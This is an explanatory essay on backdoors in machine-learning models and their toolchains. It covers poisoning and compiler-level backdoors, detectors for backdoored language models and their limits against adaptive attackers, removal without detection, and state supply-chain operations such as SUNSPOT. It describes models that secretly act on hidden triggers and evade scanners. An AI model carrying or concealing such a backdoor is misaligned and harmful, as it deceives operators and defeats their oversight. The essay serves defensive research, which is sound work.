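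Even with unlimited computing power, a tester could do only slightly better than chance at telling such a model from an untampered one, and that advantage shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. This result requires that the first layer consist of fixed random numbers, that later layers roughly preserve distances, and that inputs be whole numbers within a limited range. Ordinary language models don't meet the first condition because training changes their first layer.

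Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that if an attacker plants a backdoor only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples could learn which inputs trigger it. The attack works only if the model can learn this rule from the labels during training, so the defender could learn it by running the same training.

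Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers. When the trigger depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's models recognised it with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy and the defender's with 85 to 93 per cent. When it depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, neither did better than guessing.

However, the defender needs correctly labelled examples of the trigger, and may have none if they have never seen the backdoor activate. The theorem also does not cover attackers who edit the weights or tamper with the randomness, as a corrupted tool could, so it offers less reassurance about a poisoned toolchain than about poisoned data.

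### Where the test takes place

An accurate test of the weights can still miss a backdoor that is somewhere else. ImpNet is in neither the data nor the weights, and DcL-BD becomes active only after compilation. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some backdoors, including ImpNet, can be detected reliably only at the stage where the attacker inserts them.

Testing the deployed system covers everything the user will run, but the test then depends on the compiler, driver and firmware under suspicion. Many detection methods examine a model's internal signals as well as its answers. In a system compromised by ImpNet, the signals from the model's layers would look normal because ImpNet's trigger detector sits outside those layers. Malicious firmware could also return clean weights to a scanner.

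A team could run the scanner on a separate machine with a different toolchain. This would give a more trustworthy reading of the weights, but it would not test the system that people use. The team could also compare the model's answers on the two machines, but a toolchain that altered answers only in response to a trigger would pass unless the tests included that trigger.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

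A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues analysed a version of randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over noisy copies of an input. If the noise is much larger than the change the attacker makes to an input, the altered input gets nearly the same answer as the original. But too much noise makes the model less accurate, and an attacker who knows the noise level can design a backdoor to withstand it.

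Further training is also an unreliable way to remove a backdoor. The same researchers proved that an attacker can convert any neural network into one of similar size that gives identical answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A user would probably notice that training had no effect, which makes the attack less practical, but the result shows that further training isn't guaranteed to work. Retraining from scratch with clean tools removes backdoors in the weights, but it gives up the savings from using a supplied model.

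Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal without detection to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. They begin with a program that adds and subtracts whole numbers, keeping only the last two digits in the version here, and gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three results:

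17 + 60 = 77, 25 − 60 = 65, 77 + 65 = 42.

25 − 60 is −35, which becomes 65 when 100 is added, and 142 becomes 42 when 100 is subtracted. The random number cancels out. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45 per cent, so the user can repeat the process with other random numbers and take the most common result. The program cannot reliably corrupt the answer to 17 + 25 because the user never asks for that sum directly.

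The same idea works for a model if its correct answers lie close to a linear function of the input. The defender picks two random points on a line through the input, runs the model on them, and extrapolates from the two results to estimate the correct answer for the original input. Repeating this and taking the median removes the effect of a few malicious answers. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables, but in the basic version the error does.

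Goldwasser and colleagues also cover polynomials and some simple yes-or-no rules, such as shallow decision trees. These are much simpler than the tasks people give language models, and they call their results preliminary. They explain why adding noise to an input is not enough against a malicious supplier. The supplier can backdoor a model so that it is wrong about one person's tax return and every similar return, without noticeably reducing its overall accuracy. Small changes to the return will then not correct the model's answer.

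The method uses only the model's answers, so it should work equally well whether the backdoor came from the weights or the compiler. The defender would still need a trustworthy machine to choose the random points and combine the answers, and the system running the model would have to answer each question independently of the others.

### Detecting backdoors in language models

Most practical work looks for the traces that learned backdoors leave. Microsoft describes a scanner that uses three such traces. A backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoned training examples, it concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it often responds to incomplete versions of the trigger. The scanner first prompts the model with formatting markers from its chat template, which can make it reproduce memorised text. It then picks out suspicious fragments and ranks them by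 how strongly the model reacts. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that this prompting can often recover a complete poisoning example, including the trigger.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models backdoored to write insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters.

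The method depends on the model's output containing what it memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried this step on a model with a backdoor triggered by an obsessive tone about a fictional series, such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to look for the trigger without running the model. A calculation on the weights ranks every token in the vocabulary, and the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models. A defender could do this without an accelerator or an ML compiler, so the test would avoid several suspect tools. However, the method found none of the 16 triggers when the attacker had adapted to it.

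Other detectors check for a trigger while people use the model. *ConfGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for unusually high and steady confidence as the model writes its answer. *LoRAScan* (2026), which checks models adapted with LoRA, found that ConfGuard worked well when the backdoor made the model refuse requests but poorly when the backdoor made it produce harmful or negative text. LoRAScan blocked 98.49 per cent of 12,475 inputs with triggers and let through 96.59 per cent of 12,475 clean inputs.

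Equal numbers of triggered and harmless requests make a good laboratory test, but triggers are rare in real use. If one request in a million contained a trigger, a detector with LoRAScan's error rates would block about 34,000 harmless requests for each triggered one. An operator would need an efficient second check to tell them apart.

Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, has had its best results when the researchers already know something about the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with one and eight billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal signals into simpler features. Some features almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from those without it, but they did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing other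 features could stop the switch.

Simple classifiers called probes can also detect from a model's internal signals that it is about to misbehave. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a test in which a probe ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99 per cent of the time, even when its training examples did not contain the trigger. Probes could stop a backdoor as it activates, but they do not tell an auditor in advance what the trigger is. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to a trigger based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They succeeded with deliberately simple backdoors, but their methods failed in more realistic settings.

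## What changes when the attacker is a state?

Most of the defences described so far rely on the attacker having limited time and reach. An intelligence agency can spend years on one target, and it may have legal power over the company that makes the target's tools. Outside machine learning, the public record includes a plan by US government researchers to corrupt a build tool and a Russian operation that corrupted a real build.

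### Strawhorse and SUNSPOT

In March 2015 the news site The Intercept published secret documents that Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, had leaked. *The CIA Campaign to Steal Apple's Secrets* (2015), Transcend Media Service's repost of the site's article, describes a "multi-year, sustained effort" by researchers working with the CIA to break the security of iPhones and iPads. One project, Strawhorse, altered Xcode, the software developers use to build apps for Apple's devices. The altered copy would add spying code to every app a developer built with it, without the developer's knowledge.

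The evidence about Strawhorse is thin. The archive record for the CIA's *Strawhorse* (2015) describes a one-page summary of a talk and dates it to 2008, but the talk was about Xcode 4.1, which Apple didn't release until 2011. EFF, a digital-rights group, more plausibly places the talk at a 2012 CIA conference and says the speakers came from Sandia National Laboratories, a contractor for the US Department of Energy. Engadget's *How the CIA planned to hijack Apple's developer tools* (2015) noted that there was no information on how the CIA would get the altered Xcode onto developers' machines, or whether it seriously meant to. The documents show that government researchers had worked out the attack but don't identify a victim.

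SUNSPOT had thousands of potential victims. It was an implant on the build server of SolarWinds, whose Orion software helps organisations manage their computer networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, published in January 2021, explains how it worked:

1. SUNSPOT watched the server for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that built Orion.
2. When an Orion build began, it replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor called SUNBURST.
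3. MsBuild compiled the altered file along with the rest of Orion.
4. When MsBuild finished, SUNSPOT put the original file back and deleted its temporary copy.

A developer who read the file before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as a normal update. According to CrowdStrike, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Injecting a Backdoor into SolarWinds Orion* (2021), the attackers added several safeguards to keep the build from failing, because a failure might have alerted the developers. For example, SUNSPOT checked the original file's hash and replaced the file only if it was the version the attackers expected.

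That check had the same weakness as Thompson's search for fixed lines of text. If SolarWinds had edited the file, SUNSPOT would have left it unchanged and the next release would have been clean. SUNSPOT also didn't reproduce itself, so this was a malicious build rather than a trusting-trust attack in the strict sense. The operation is still the best evidence that a state will attack a build process, because the US government attributed it to Russia's foreign intelligence service in April 2021.

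### Time, routes and power over vendors

The SolarWinds attackers were patient. They probably had access by September 2019, according to Cybersecurity Dive, and were using the SUNSPOT malware by at least February 2020, according to Glexia's copy of the security catalogue MITRE ATT&CK. The security company FireEye exposed the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network. By then, up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version of SolarWinds' software.

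A state can also try several routes at once. If each of *m* routes works with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

Suppose an agency makes *m* = 10 independent attempts, each with a probability *q* = 0.1 of success. With these invented figures, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 65 per cent. The agency might try a stolen password, a flaw in a build server, a bribed engineer and a malicious contribution to an open-source dependency. It needs only one to succeed, so the defender has to guard against all of them.

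Criminals can carry out some of these attacks, but unlike states, they usually can't order a company to cooperate or secretly buy it. In 1970, the CIA and West Germany's intelligence service bought Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines. Greg Miller of The Washington Post reported in *The Intelligence Coup of the Century* (2020) that the agencies rigged the machines to let them read the messages of governments that used them. The customers had bought genuine products from the genuine supplier, so no signature or certificate would have warned them.

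Courts and laws can also put pressure on a vendor. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. The FBI needed Apple because the phone ran only software that Apple had signed. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

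A vendor that obeys such an order has to choose how widely to distribute the altered software. If it sends the software only to the target, the target's copy will have a different hash from everyone else's, and customers who compare hashes can notice. Sending it to everyone removes that clue but gives many more people a chance to find the malicious code.

### China's questions about the H20

Governments suspect each other of using chip makers in this way. NVIDIA designed the H20 chip to comply with US limits on exports to China. The US government blocked its sale there in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain the chip's "backdoor security risks" and hand over supporting documents (quotation as translated in TRT World, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20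 chips*, 2025).

The English version of Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator noted US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions on exported chips. The regulator also said that US experts, whom it did not name, had disclosed that NVIDIA's "tracking and positioning" and "remote shutdown" technologies "have matured". That claim is about what NVIDIA could build, and the statement offered no test or analysis showing that the H20 contained either function.

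NVIDIA denied the accusation the same week, saying that it "does not have 'backdoors' in our chips", as Tang (2025) reported in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a blog post addressed partly to American policymakers, the company also argued that building in such controls would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper chip of 1993, a US government design that encrypted communications but let the government read them, and in which researchers found serious flaws.

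Outsiders can't settle the dispute by inspecting the chip, because they can't read its firmware. NVIDIA could also deny a backdoor in good faith if an agency had added it without the company's knowledge, either through a recruited employee or through a build server, as Russia did with Orion. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Suspicion affected the H20's sales anyway. In August 2025 Chinese authorities sent companies notices discouraging them from using the chip, particularly for government work, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

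### Location checks on exported chips

The Chip Security Act, the American proposal that worried China, aims to stop smugglers from taking advanced chips to countries where the US bans their sale. One of its sponsors, the congressman and physicist Bill Foster, said in May 2025 that "we have the technical tools" to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands.

A location check can use the time a chip takes to answer a message. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* describes NVIDIA's version, an optional software update that measures communication delays with the company's own servers. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server receives an answer after *t* milliseconds, including the journey both ways, the chip can be at most

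*d* = 150 × *t* kilometres

away. If a server in Singapore got an answer after 4 milliseconds, for example, the chip would be within 600 kilometres and so could not be in China. A slow answer proves little, because the network may have been busy.

The server also has to verify that the right chip answered. NVIDIA's version relies on the GPU's confidential-computing functions, which include signed reports. Researchers have extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD processors, and anyone who did the same with the GPU's key could have a computer in Singapore answer for a GPU in China.

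Security experts disagree about the risk of adding such a check. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that the check would give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. Specialists cited by TRT World think a vendor can verify location without weakening the chip or exposing customers' data. The risk depends largely on the design, because a program that only reports a signed time gives an attacker less to exploit than firmware that accepts commands from outside.

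The bill has become more flexible since lawmakers introduced it:

| Date | What the proposal asked for |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification", within 180 days of becoming law |
| July 2025 | A choice of methods in a draft, including site audits, certifications by a US company and location checks by timed messages |
| March 2026 | Stronger checks against smuggling, with no compulsory tracking technology or remote shutdown |
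| December 2026 | A mechanism for tracking location or monitoring inventory |

The wording in the May row comes from the bill that US senators introduced, and the July draft comes from the House Rules Committee. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the March version 42 to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

On 3 December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to unnamed sources cited by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill won't become law unless Congress passes the package, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

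The industry's position has shifted too. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster later said NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." He had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation.

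On 30 November NVIDIA announced that "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify their chips' identity and location for US government audits. More than 100,000 data-centre GPUs already used the software, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*.

This somewhat weakens NVIDIA's earlier argument. Its blog post distinguished hardware backdoors from "optional software features, controlled by the user", and NVIDIA described the fleet software as optional when it introduced it in December 2025. The software is no longer optional for a neocloud in Malaysia. It still reports on the chip without controlling it, so the change does not contradict the company's denial of kill switches.

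Foster's next proposal would come closer to what China fears. He told MIT Technology Review that he intends to introduce a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The chip would have to verify the licence before it could connect, so the issuer could disable a chip by refusing to renew its licence. This would be a declared control rather than a secret backdoor, but an intruder who took over the licensing system could also disable chips.

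### Why diversity helps less against a state

A user who distrusts one vendor can check its results with another's tools, as Wheeler does with a second compiler. Suppose the user has *k* checkers, and an attacker subverts each with probability *p*. If these events are independent, the attacker subverts all of them with probability *p*^*k*. But a state may have a single means of subverting them all, such as a law that applies to every vendor or a component they share. If this shared cause occurs with probability *c*, the chance that every checker fails is

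*P* = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *p*^*k*.

The table uses *p* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.02. These figures are purely illustrative, because nobody has measured either probability.

| Number of checkers | All fail, if independent | All fail, with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.118 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.021 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.020 |

With three checkers, the shared cause makes total failure about 21 times as likely. Adding three more hardly helps, because *P* can never fall below *c*. Replacing one of the original three with a checker that the shared cause does not affect would help more.

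Repeating an NVIDIA calculation on an AMD GPU or a Google TPU offers much less protection against the US government or an intruder at TSMC than against a compromise at NVIDIA alone. NVIDIA, AMD and Google are all American companies, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures advanced chips for all three. Machine-learning compilers also share code. NVIDIA's CUDA compiler, AMD's compiler, XLA and Triton all use LLVM, an open-source collection of compiler components.

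Even programs written separately tend to fail together. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers ran each version on a million random tests, and 23 versions passed more than 99.9 per cent of them.

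At least two versions failed on each of 1,255 tests. If the failures had been independent, the versions' individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such cases. Eight versions failed together on two of the tests. Some programmers, though working separately, had made similar mistakes on the harder parts of the problem.

The experiment concerned honest mistakes, so it can't provide a value of *c* for sabotage. It also counted two versions as failing together even if their wrong answers differed, but a user comparing two toolchains would notice the difference. A state with power over two vendors would therefore have to make both tools produce the same wrong result, which is harder than corrupting each of them.

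A user can make the attack harder still by choosing checkers from rival countries. The US and Chinese governments are unlikely to cooperate on a backdoor, so if an NVIDIA GPU and a Huawei accelerator gave the same result, a user could largely rule out secret interference by either government acting alone. Few organisations could do this in practice, because export controls limit who can own both kinds of chip. The two chips' results would also normally agree only approximately. A user can also reduce the risk that one attacker has compromised every checker by writing a simple one in private, as Wheeler suggests.

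### RAND's highest security level

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, lists 38 ways of attacking an AI company and defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Level 5, or SL5, should stop most of the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. Such an operation might involve 1,000 specialists, several years and a budget of up to $1 billion, with access to state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

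At SL5, a company would keep its weights on a completely isolated network and disable most communication at the hardware level. It would also inspect devices regularly and prove mathematically that the designs of key hardware meet their specifications (formal verification). Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could reach this level in 2024, and that doing so would take new research and probably help from national-security agencies.

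RAND's levels concern the theft of weights, and a defence against theft may do little against sabotage. An isolated network makes it hard to send out a large model, but a backdoor like ImpNet's doesn't need to send anything out. It could enter with a compiler update and take effect on a machine that never connects to the internet. Stuxnet, malware widely attributed to the US and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant whose control systems were not connected to the internet. Investigators think it probably got in on a USB stick.

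The SL5 Task Force, which is working out how AI companies could reach RAND's highest security level, treats supply-chain security as one of its main subjects, alongside machines, networks, buildings and staff. Supply-chain work has to start early because, although a company can replace a compromised package in an afternoon, it may have to wait years for a chip with firmware that outsiders can inspect.

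### People, diversity, provenance or theft

In the summary of his lecture, Thompson wrote, "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." That trust offers less protection against a state, which can get around honest people. At SolarWinds, the attackers changed clean code after the developers had finished writing it. A secret legal order may also prevent an employee from warning anyone. But people can also expose a government's secrets, as Snowden did with Strawhorse.

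Wheeler's method, diverse double-compiling, depends less on people's character and makes an attack harder for anyone, including a state. It is strongest for compilers with published source code and weakest for closed firmware and chips, where a state has the most power over vendors.

Clifford and colleagues, who built ImpNet, conclude that a secure model needs assured provenance throughout its pipeline, including the data, architecture, compiler and hardware. Provenance would have helped against SUNSPOT only if someone had recorded the source file that the compiler actually read, on a machine the attackers did not control. It would not have helped Crypto AG's customers, because the company could have given them a complete and accurate history of every machine it sold.

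Others, including Cox, think attackers will usually choose something easier than a trusting-trust attack, and the recent package thefts support this view. A state may also prefer theft because stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas a backdoor is useful only if the victim keeps using the model and the trigger appears. Even the SolarWinds operation, which had the access needed for sabotage, seems to have been for espionage.

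This is a good argument for protecting passwords and weights before compilers, but it is weaker for models that governments use in weapons or intelligence work. An attacker might gain more from making such a model give one wrong answer at the right moment than from copying it. Stuxnet, for example, changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings. That sabotage was worth years of work to its creators even if they stole nothing from the plant.
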